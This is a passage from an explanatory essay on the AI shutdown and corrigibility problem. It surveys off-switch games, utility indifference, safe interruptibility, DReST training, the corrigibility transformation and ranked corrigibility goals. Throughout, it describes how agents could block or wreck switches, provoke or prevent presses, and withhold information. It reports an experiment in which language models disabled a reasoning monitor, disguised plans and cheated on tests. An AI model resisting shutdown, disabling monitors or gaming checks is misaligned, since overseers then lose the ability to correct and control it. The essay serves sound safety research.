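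In their simulations, the robot is fairly obedient at first but becomes less so as it learns, until it follows only orders to do what it would have chosen anyway. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, though it takes longer to learn what she wants. This is a problem for the off switch because the robot's incentive to defer fades. After years of living with someone, a robot may have little left to learn from her reaching for the switch.

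Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. A robot with another source might disable the switch first, learn about its goal from that source, and then decide whether to go ahead. For example, NEO could keep its owner away from the button while it searched her email for any mention of the papers.

Milli and colleagues think robots should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They would like robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey. But they think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors, so for now they want designers to err on the side of obedience.

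*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a more hopeful picture of repeated play. In its simulation, an agent learned to ask for help near danger and to act alone elsewhere. The paper's theorems, however, require designers to set the costs and penalties correctly.

### A wrong list of possible goals

A machine's uncertainty about its goal helps only if the right goal is among those it considers. For example, a heating system that assumes its owner always wants the house either warmer or cooler will not follow an order to leave the heating alone, because under either goal, turning it up or down is a better choice. Milli and colleagues give an abstract version of this case. They also found in simulations that robots that ignored some of the things people cared about obeyed less than they should, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that tracked irrelevant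 things as well as the relevant ones were more obedient, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of the damage a single programming error could do (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework the off-switch game comes from). A robot can take a safe action, always worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case they are in. Nine robots in ten have the right description of these possibilities and learn from her orders which case they face. The tenth has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders.

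A faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose by using the robot, however well she chooses her orders. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because a faulty robot will judge the order to stop by the same wrong numbers. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, she can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route on which the switch does not work, the faulty one will take it, and she will again face the losses.

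Milli and colleagues had proposed a way to catch such errors. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether its own method would have led it to follow them. If the method often disagrees with the person, the robot's list of goals is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots that were missing features. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. During the initial period, the person chooses the good action every time, and the robot passes the test because it predicts the label correctly. It then stops obeying and does the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to stop.

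*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this exchange as a debate over whether the robot's treating a shutdown as evidence about its goal is a feature or a bug. It seems to be a feature as long as the designers have described the possible goals correctly. But people mostly want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, which could include a mistake in that description. Carey therefore wants the switch to use a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify separately, that can override the rest of the system even if the rest is full of errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He thinks this is feasible, but his own attempts to achieve it by rewarding the system for shutting down fail.

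### When the robot knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the owner knows at least as much about the papers as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot with no fault in its goal may still bypass a person who never makes a mistake.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0 of her operating system, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. She knows the version and the assistant knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

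| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. Her best choice is to stop it on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff over all four cases is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern and stop it on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other arrangement.

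If the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always defer to her without loss, and if the robot knows everything she knows, it never needs to. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the robot defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits for a person who can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, its best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking her, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her better information lets them avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant asks her solely about the type of code that can cause the disaster.

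If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer, and in the first example the average payoff would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant pass on only part of the information can make it defer less than if it could tell her nothing. They also consider a person who draws no conclusion from the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to withhold it.

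By assumption, the assistant bypasses her only when that serves her better, so someone who completely trusted the numbers in the table would have little use for an off switch. But Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so maximising it is not always good for her. That seems right, and it is close to Carey's point.

Like the original, their model also leaves out any loss from asking. In the example of the papers, waiting for a perfect owner gains 4, so if the delay or interruption caused her a loss of more than 4, the robot would throw the papers away without asking.

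### Whether the robot values learning

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why a machine uncertain about human preferences might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not learn what people prefer.

The first reason concerns the comparison between waiting and free information. If the owner never errs, the comparison holds for almost any sensible way of making decisions, because waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U is. If she can err, the robot's attitude to risk matters. For example, a surgical robot might judge each option by its worst possible result. Carrying on has a 0.6 chance of helping the patient, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance of doing harm, which is worth −10. Stopping is worth 0 if carrying on would have done harm, but −20 if it would have helped. The robot can ask a surgeon who makes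 one mistake in a hundred.

A robot that maximised expected utility would ask her, because asking has an expected utility of about 5.8 and carrying on has one of 2. But the worst result of asking is −20, if she stops the operation by mistake, while the worst result of carrying on is −10, so the cautious robot carries on without asking. A defender of the off-switch game could answer that designers should build robots that maximise expected utility. Designers would then have one more thing to get right, and it is hard to check in a system that learns its habits through training.

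Neth's second reason is that pressing the button may reveal little about what the owner wants. She might stop NEO because she is tired or because a visitor has talked her into it, and in either case the robot would learn little about whether she needs the papers. The more weight the robot gives to such explanations, the more it will treat her pressing the button like the lightning. The robot might also make the opposite mistake of taking her passing moods for settled preferences, then become confident of them and stop asking.

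### Several people at one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the person in their game could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, but they leave adding a second person to future work. Adding a second person with an off switch can make the robot less willing to defer, even if both people want exactly the same thing. Suppose NEO has two owners who make mistakes independently, each with probability e, and either of them can stop it. A good action then goes ahead only if both judge it correctly, and the robot stops deferring once e exceeds about 0.35, compared with 0.4 for one owner. If it takes both owners to stop the robot, the threshold rises to about 0.45.

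Conflicting wishes are a harder problem. Suppose one owner, Ana, wants NEO to vacuum tonight, which is worth 10 to her, while her housemate Ben is trying to sleep. The noise is worth either −4 or −12 to Ben, with equal probability. If the robot's goal is their combined total, vacuuming is worth either 6 or −2, which averages 2. Ben has the switch and presses it whenever something is bad for him, so he will press it in both cases. Waiting for him is therefore worth 0, and the robot does better by bypassing him, even though he is not mistaken about what he wants. If Ben judged by the total instead, he would press the switch only when the noise was worth −12 to him, and waiting would be worth 3.

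When Ben presses the switch, the robot learns what he wants, but no number of presses by him or Ana would settle how much his sleep should count against her clean floor. The robot needs a rule for combining their wishes, and the designers have to supply it. Making the robot serve only one person, perhaps whoever pays the subscription, is also a rule about whose wishes count. The law may decide who can order the robot to stop, but a robot that serves several people would still need a way to weigh what they want. On this view, the people who choose the rule have more say over the robot's purpose than the person at the switch, who only fills in the details.

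Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, doubt that human wishes should ultimately decide what a machine does. What people want is not always good, and they argue that a machine should reason about which ends are worth pursuing as well as about what people would like. They agree with Russell that the machine must stay uncertain, but they find his use of uncertainty ad hoc, and think that designing a machine to respond to good reasons would explain why uncertainty matters and what kind it needs. Their proposal would help with Ana and Ben if the machine reasoned well. It would also give the machine grounds to bypass anyone whose ends it judged bad, so whether it left the switch alone would depend on how unsure it was of its own moral conclusions.

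## The view that the switch should make no difference to what the machine wants

A robot that leaves the switch alone because it is unsure of its goal may interfere with the switch once it feels sure, even though it could be wrong. Holders of the third view look for a safeguard that works whatever the robot knows, and even if its goal is bad. The designers keep the robot's goal but change how it counts a shutdown, so that stopping neither serves the goal nor harms it. The robot should then have no reason to use resources to cause or prevent a shutdown.

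### Compensating the machine

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to make a machine indifferent to whether its switch is pressed, which he called utility indifference. "Corrigibility", a paper he later wrote with Soares and others, analysed the idea. Designers add a correcting term to the machine's utility function. Whenever someone presses the switch, the term gives the machine exactly as much utility as it loses by stopping.

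Take again the robot whose task is worth 100, which has a 0.2 chance of being shut down and can block its switch at a cost of 1. Leaving the switch alone was worth 80 and blocking it was worth 99. If the robot receives a compensating 100 when someone presses the switch, its options are worth:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (0 + 100) = 100
- Block the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

The robot now leaves the switch alone, however likely a shutdown is. It also has no reason to provoke one, since that would take effort and gain it nothing.

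The compensation has to change with the value of the task. If it stays at 100 while the task's value rises to 150, leaving the switch alone is worth 140 and blocking it is worth 149. If the task's value falls to 60, leaving the switch alone is worth 68 and giving up 1 to make sure that someone presses it is worth 99, so the robot would rather be off. The compensation therefore has to equal the current expected value of carrying on minus the current expected value of shutting down.

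Even with the right compensation, the robot is indifferent to whether its switch works. Suppose the switch is broken and repairing it would lower the robot's utility by 1. The robot expects a utility of 100 whether or not the switch works, so a repair would leave it with 99. It will not repair the switch, or tell its owner about the fault if doing so takes any time. This fails Soares and colleagues' condition that a machine should tend to repair its safety measures, or at least report the fault.

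The robot would also wreck a working switch for a very small gain. If taking the battery out of the emergency stop's receiver let it finish slightly sooner, and the time saved was worth 0.5, it would take the battery. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about machines that build other machines. A compensated robot has no reason to give its helpers a switch, and has a reason to leave it out if that makes them any cheaper to build.

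The robot can also act dangerously before anyone presses the switch. Since the compensation makes up for whatever a shutdown loses, the robot plans as if there will never be one. For example, NEO might have two ways to carry a wardrobe downstairs, the quicker of which would drop it on someone if the robot stopped halfway. No matter how heavily the robot's goal counts against hurting people, the compensation rises to offset the accident, so the robot chooses the quicker way.

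The way designers calculate the compensation can also give the robot a reason to get its switch pressed. Suppose the task is worth 120 on good days and 80 on bad days, and the two are equally common. Designers set the compensation at the task's average value on days when nobody presses the switch. If the robot gets someone to press the switch on every bad day, only good days count toward the average. The compensation is then 120, and the robot expects 120 instead of 100. Designers can prevent this by setting the compensation at what the task would have been worth that same day without the press, but the robot then needs a reliable way to work out what would have happened.

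None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined met all their conditions. The online essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* summarizes their paper as showing that one simple proposal after another gives the machine a reason to manipulate the button.

### Learning from interruptions

A compensated robot is a planner with a utility function that its designers can write down. Many robots instead use reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Such a robot could learn to avoid the people who stop it, just because the stops repeatedly reduce its reward.

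In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Sarsa, another common method, needs a small change.

Both methods keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they update it using the reward the robot has just received plus an estimate of what will come next. For the second part, Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action that the robot does take. (Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

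Suppose that NEO earns 10 for tidying the kitchen and 12 for tidying the study. Its owner works in the study and stops the robot on half of its visits, and it earns nothing when she does. Leaving aside exploration and delay, the two methods value going into the study as follows:

- Sarsa: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6
- Q-learning: the larger of 12 and 0, which is 12

The Sarsa robot learns to stay in the kitchen, where nobody stops it, while the Q-learning robot keeps going to the study. Orseau and Armstrong change Sarsa so that it updates its estimate with the action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one its owner imposed. This brings the value of the study back to 12.

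This works because the designers treat a stop as overriding the robot's choice rather than as an event the robot should learn to expect. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that this distinction matters while an agent is learning but not afterwards, when only its finished behaviour counts.

Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that safe interruptibility requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the signals that stop it. That seems a serious limit for advanced robots. A robot that knows about its switch and can plan ahead can work out, even if it has never been shut down, that a press would end its work and that blocking the switch would better serve its goal. Safe interruptibility keeps a robot from learning an aversion to the switch from experience, but it does not remove an aversion that follows from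 the robot's goal.

### Preferences between runs of equal length

"What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem" argues that the trouble with planners comes from requiring them to rank every outcome. Suppose NEO's evening can end with the kitchen clean, with the kitchen half clean, or with the robot switched off. Its owner wants it to spend effort on getting the kitchen from half clean to clean, but not on causing or preventing shutdown. By the reasoning of Thornley's second theorem, NEO can't value being off exactly as much as both kitchens, so it must have no ranking between being off and either of them. Utility indifference avoids this conclusion only by giving shutdown a new value whenever the value of the task changes.

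Thornley accepts the conclusion. His theorems assume that an agent can rank any two prospects, so he proposes training agents that cannot. They would have preferences only between histories of equal length, where a history ends when the agent shuts down. Such an agent would prefer three coins to two if both histories lasted an hour, but would have no preference between one coin in a one-hour history and three coins in a two-hour history. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks by chance.

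Picking by chance is not yet the same as leaving the switch alone. The link is a condition called Neutrality, under which an agent never pays a cost just to make one length more likely than another. Thornley has proved that his proposal implies Neutrality if the agent also meets some other conditions. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives an example in which an AI model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. The model could spend time on changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8. The expected scores are:

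- Leave the chances alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6
- Change them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

A model that maximises its expected score changes the chances of an earlier or later shutdown, but a neutral model does not, because doing so would make its draft one point worse whenever the shutdown happened.

"What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem" raises a difficulty that it calls trammelling. NEO might get someone to press the switch on some evenings when it would otherwise have left the kitchen half clean, then prevent a press on the same number of other evenings and clean the kitchen properly. The overall chance of a shutdown stays the same and the kitchen is properly clean more often, so the robot prefers this plan. But the people at the switch no longer decide when the robot stops.

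In the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley replies that interfering with the button uses up resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. For example, an agent might earn 1 in the first hour and 2 in the second, or spend the first hour blocking the button and earn only the 2. If it shuts down after one hour, it earns 1 by leaving the button alone and 0 by blocking it. If it shuts down after two, it earns 3 by leaving the button alone and 2 by blocking it. The agent therefore already prefers to leave the button alone, and trammelling can only fill in missing preferences, not reverse existing ones. This reply seems right for an agent that only makes a press less likely. But the kitchen plan also changes which evenings end in a press, which raises the average result on evenings without one, much as the compensated robot gained by having its bad days cut short.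 If that gain exceeds the cost of interfering, the reply does not rule out the plan.

### Training a neutral agent

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) for training such agents. They tested it on simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In these gridworlds, the agent collects coins until it shuts down after a set number of moves. It can delay the shutdown by stepping on a button.

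The agent plays the same board many times in a row. In run number i, a coin of value c earns it a reward of:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, so the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before any discount. The number of available lengths is k, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this one. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks if the agent has chosen this length more often than its fair share and grows if less often.

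Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent chose the long run in each of its first four attempts. On the fifth, it can earn at most 0.9² = 0.81 from a long run and about 1.23 from a short one. All the runs look alike to the agent, so it can't keep count and alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in each run.

Cullen and colleagues trained larger agents, based on neural networks, with two standard algorithms called PPO and A2C. Each agent took 100 million steps in training, with 32 runs on each board, and the researchers then tested it on boards it had never seen. They measured two things. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths evenly. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The averages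 over five training runs were:

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

An agent that chose one length nearly 80% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents clearly favored one length but did not always choose it. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training boards, and the DReST agents did better only on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training boards too closely. Repeating each board 32 times could have slowed learning, since an agent sees fewer different boards in the same number of steps, but the DReST agents became more useful than the ordinary agents on the test boards within 10 million steps.

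The later version of the paper applies DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about whether to ask for a longer run. They then tested them on 500 questions of a different kind, like the one about the mayor's speech, where a model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely answer on more than half of the questions for both models. After training, it was the most likely answer on 0.6% of the questions for Qwen and on none for Llama.

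These results are somewhat encouraging, because the test questions involved gambles over when shutdown would happen, which the training questions did not include. How reassuring they are depends on how a model picks its answers. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never accept a loss to delay shutdown, but one that samples answers according to their probabilities would still do so on more than a fifth of the questions. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work no matter when shutdown came. In all these tests, the models answered questions about a hypothetical shutdown and had no off switch of their own to interfere with.

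### The price in lost performance

Thorstad objects that agents like these give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 3 in a long one, and can get the long run by stepping on the button. An ordinary agent steps on the button every time and averages 3 coins. A neutral agent, which picks each length half the time, averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects everything available in each run. If the long run offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50, which is 49 fewer than the ordinary agent, and the gap grows without limit as the long run offers more.

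Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off with the money. That person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does the best it can for each length of run but ignores its power to choose the length. Thorstad thinks that agents should often prefer longer runs, because they can do more good in them, and that designers who overestimate the danger of shutdown resistance will make sacrifices for safety they do not need.

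Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They point out that an agent that collected as many coins as possible would have to prefer the longer run, and that an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. But they expect neutrality to lose much less outside the gridworlds. A neutral agent that is unsure how long it will run should act like an agent that maximises expected utility but is certain that it can't affect the odds. For example, if each length has a 50% chance whatever the agent does, a coin-maximising agent also averages 2 coins, so neutrality loses nothing.

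This reply works where people decide how long the machine runs, as they do with an off switch. Thorstad's objection still applies where the machine could properly have a say. One of the training questions in the later version asks a model to write a policy memo, which would score 7 at the normal length and 10 if the model asks for more time. The training rewards the model for asking in only half of cases, though most people who had commissioned the memo would want it to ask. A similar problem could arise with a household robot, which would have little reason to recharge if it counted a flat battery as a shutdown. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test how well neutral agents do when they are scored only on the work they complete.

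They intend the training as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goal. It is worth having only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it is, because a trainer can easily observe how long a run lasts but will find it much harder to tell whether an agent's aims are right. That is plausible, but nobody has yet compared how hard neutrality and good goals are to instil.

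### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson claims to be able to make nearly any goal accept shutdown without losing performance. The method, called the corrigibility transformation, treats shutdown as one kind of update to a machine's goal, and it applies to updates that arrive through channels the designers have designated. It has three parts:

1. The machine gets the option of refusing any update at no cost.
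2. It scores each action by how well it predicts the original goal would go if it took that action and refused all updates. It receives this score when it chooses the action, and it cares about nothing later.
3. It receives a small bonus for choosing to accept updates, whether or not one arrives.

In symbols, the reward for an action a is Q(a, refuse) + δ if the machine accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it does not. Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot from the earlier example would score its options like this:

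| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse orders to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept them | 80 | 100.1 |
| Block the switch, refuse orders to stop | 99 | 99 |
| Block the switch, accept them | 99 | 99.1 |

Because the robot can refuse an order without losing anything, blocking the switch would be wasted effort, and the bonus then leads it to accept orders rather than refuse them. It gets the bonus for being willing to stop, so it has no reason to provoke an order. If the designers had programmed it to obey every order and changed nothing else, it would have compared 80 with 99 and blocked the switch first.

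Hudson tested this in a gridworld where an agent had to cross tiles that sometimes sent a shutdown signal on its way to a target. One tile stood for a designated channel and another for an undesignated one, and the agent could press a button to disable either. Hudson wanted it to disable only the undesignated one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents with an ordinary goal, with extra rewards for updates, or with a fixed rule to accept updates almost never did.

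In a second gridworld, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe or unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted agents to pick everything as before and accept the update if it came, and the transformed agents stayed closest to this behaviour. Agents given large rewards for updates did nearly as well, but they sometimes walked past ripe fruit to find a supervised piece and get updated.

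The third test used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks that a model could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the instructions set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the monitor could be disabled, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the method leaves the original goal unchanged. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the test shows that the models can follow a description of such a goal, but not whether training would give a model the goal itself.

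The proof that the method loses no performance covers the time before anyone sends an update, and depends on several assumptions. The machine's original goal must not include preserving that goal for its own sake. An action must have the same results whichever goal the machine has, an assumption that could fail if people treat a machine differently because they know its goal. The machine also needs good predictions of long-run value, which it would usually have to learn. For machines that build other machines, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any that are not also corrigible, but this assumes that designers can list the actions that would create such a machine.

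Interfering with the switch must also lower the robot's score. If wrecking it would raise the score by 0.5, a transformed robot will wreck it, just as the compensated one would. Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the channels at least slightly disadvantageous to the machine, and concedes that a machine might still disable one as a side effect of something else. A transformed robot also would not give up 1 point to repair a broken switch, since the repair would lower its score from 100.1 to 99.1. Thornley's neutral agent would not make the repair either, because it gives up nothing to make an early shutdown more or less likely. A machine that is indifferent to the switch has no reason to maintain it, so people would have to do that themselves or give the machine a separate reason to.

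Whoever controls the designated channel can also change a transformed robot's goal, because the robot accepts a new goal as readily as a shutdown. An ordinary off switch would only let them stop it. Hudson warns that someone could use the channel to turn a machine with a broadly beneficial goal to private ends, and suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to settle who may send updates and which ones.

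## The view that accepting shutdown should itself be the goal

A robot that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to repair it. Holders of the fourth view would give the robot a reason by making shutdown part of its final goal, ahead of any task. Control of the switch would then help define the robot's purpose, because the designers would have made the switch part of that purpose. Some holders of this view want a machine whose main goal is to keep its principal able to correct and stop it. Others want a machine that prefers to be off and does tasks only because people will switch it off in return.

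### Corrigibility that corrects itself

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that designers do not need to get the goal of corrigibility exactly right. He imagined a machine that acts on a person's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the machine itself. When she presses the off button, it turns off because it predicts she wants it to. The robot in the off-switch game might overrule her if it calculated that she was making a mistake, but Christiano's machine would first predict whether she would object to being overruled. He thinks this is easy to predict, even for a machine that has little other information about her.

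Suppose NEO believes its owner wants old papers thrown out after a month, but she wants to keep them for a year. If its final goal were its own version of her wishes, it would have a reason to protect that version from change and to pass it on to any robot it helped to build. A corrigible robot knows she would want its mistakes fixed, even if it doesn't know what they are, so it tells her what rule it is following, lets her change it, and tries to build successors that share her preferences rather than its faulty copy of them. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a machine that starts close enough to corrigibility will tend to move closer.

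The argument works for mistakes about papers, but less well for mistakes about correction. If NEO wrongly believes that its owner doesn't want to hear about its errors, it will hide them from her, including this mistaken belief. So the machine has to be roughly right about correction from the start. Christiano also concedes that a machine trained to be corrigible could lose that trait in unfamiliar situations, and that this kind of corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures.

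Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote "Corrigibility" with Soares and others, also worries that a machine could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, but behave very differently once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the machine reasons rather than be something it reasons about. Their arguments alone can't settle who is right, because that depends on what training produces.

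### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms accepts that there is a basin, but doubts that training machines to satisfy people's immediate preferences is enough to make them corrigible. In *0. CAST*, the overview of a 2024 essay series, he proposes training a machine for corrigibility alone, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). He thinks it is probably a bad idea to make corrigibility one desirable property among many.

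Any other final goal could outweigh corrigibility if the stakes were high enough, just as a valuable enough task outweighed the coffee robot's dislike of overriding a person. A robot whose only final goal was corrigibility would still fetch coffee, but as an instrumental goal, because its principal had asked for it. If she told it to stop halfway to the kitchen, it would have no reason to continue.

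In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms suggest several ways to train language models with this goal. Developers could reward a model for scoring well on a formal measure of corrigibility as it interacts with simulated principals, or give it written principles that cover only corrigibility. They could also have testers try to provoke it into resisting correction. The formal measure would have to be well chosen. If it equated a principal's power with the number of options open to her, for example, a machine might keep creating options she did not want, and might resist switching to a better measure that would lower its score.

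Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, reports him as saying that essentially no empirical work has followed, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers.

### Ranking obedience above the task

A less drastic option is to keep the task as a goal but rank it last. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives a machine five goals, in descending order of weight:

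1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Leave the off switch working as well as it would if the machine did nothing.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The machine multiplies its score on each goal by that goal's weight and adds the results. Suppose that NEO's task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, and that the first four goals have weights of 73, 43, 42 and 41. Waiting scores +1 on the first goal and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 73 = 146. NEO could gain at most 145 by not waiting, from 2 × 42 for truthfulness, 41 for future options and 20 for the task. The second goal can't count against waiting, because waiting does not affect the switch. NEO therefore asks about the papers even if it is certain that they are rubbish and its owner is wrong half the time. In the off-switch game,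 it would have thrown them out without asking.

The fourth goal needs more care, because an action might close off options only slightly. A penalty of 0.1 would count against NEO as 0.1 × 41 = 4.1, which is less than the 20 at stake in the task. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up so that the task can't outweigh them.

He proves that, for a single decision, the best policy for a machine with suitable weights is always to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth. This holds regardless of what the machine and the person each know or how error-prone she is. The proof assumes that the machine scores itself correctly on each goal and that a waiting machine stops when ordered to. A second theorem shows that when the scores contain small errors, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to them.

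A third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to machines that build other machines with the same goals, but only under very restrictive conditions. The margin by which the fourth goal outweighs the task must be larger than the most the machine could gain across all later rounds. That margin is smaller than the fourth weight, while the possible gain in a single later round, before discounting, is more than eight times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if the machine values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon becomes too high to be useful. A household robot that plans its day is far from meeting these conditions.

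Even a perfectly corrigible machine may do harm, since a careless owner can approve a harmful action. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. His proof that his machine does at least as well as 0 on average assumes that the person orders a stop whenever she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown, and that being off is not itself harmful. Someone who has to approve everything her robot does is unlikely to stay that vigilant for long. Hudson objects that earlier work specifies no goal that is both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and a robot that has to ask before every action seems open to that objection.

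### Whoever becomes the principal

Nayebi describes corrigibility as an "amoral" target for safety because it leaves out most of what people value. This makes it easier to specify, but gives the machine no grounds for refusing a bad principal. If a thief became the principal of a robot whose only goal was corrigibility, the robot would do what he asked and protect his ability to correct it as carefully as it had protected the owner's. A government or company that became the principal of millions of such machines would have a workforce that never refused an order.

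Much therefore depends on how the machine identifies its principal. If the principal is whoever knows a password, anyone who steals the password becomes the principal. If it is a particular named person, the machine may ignore a court that has taken away her authority. Developers publish rules about whose orders count, but a machine follows them only as long as nobody rewrites them. Nayebi shows that if an attacker can change a machine's goals, no program can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will eventually stop, and this is known to be impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible.

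Harms can't answer the objection by adding a second final goal, such as protecting the innocent, because that goal might outweigh corrigibility. A machine able to refuse a thief could also refuse its rightful owner by mistake. Defenders of corrigibility can reasonably say that laws and institutions should choose the principals, but those institutions would have to be good enough to control machines that never object.

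The same feature makes it hard for two parties to use a corrigible machine to enforce an agreement between them, since neither could trust a machine that the other could override. If the machine answered to a court instead, the parties would have to trust whoever controlled the court.

### Machines that want to be off

A machine whose final goal is to be off has no reason to resist its switch, because shutdown achieves that goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a small change in rewards can produce such a machine. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run in full. They define its death as the point after which it receives no more information and takes no more actions, and show that death has a value of 0 in its calculations.

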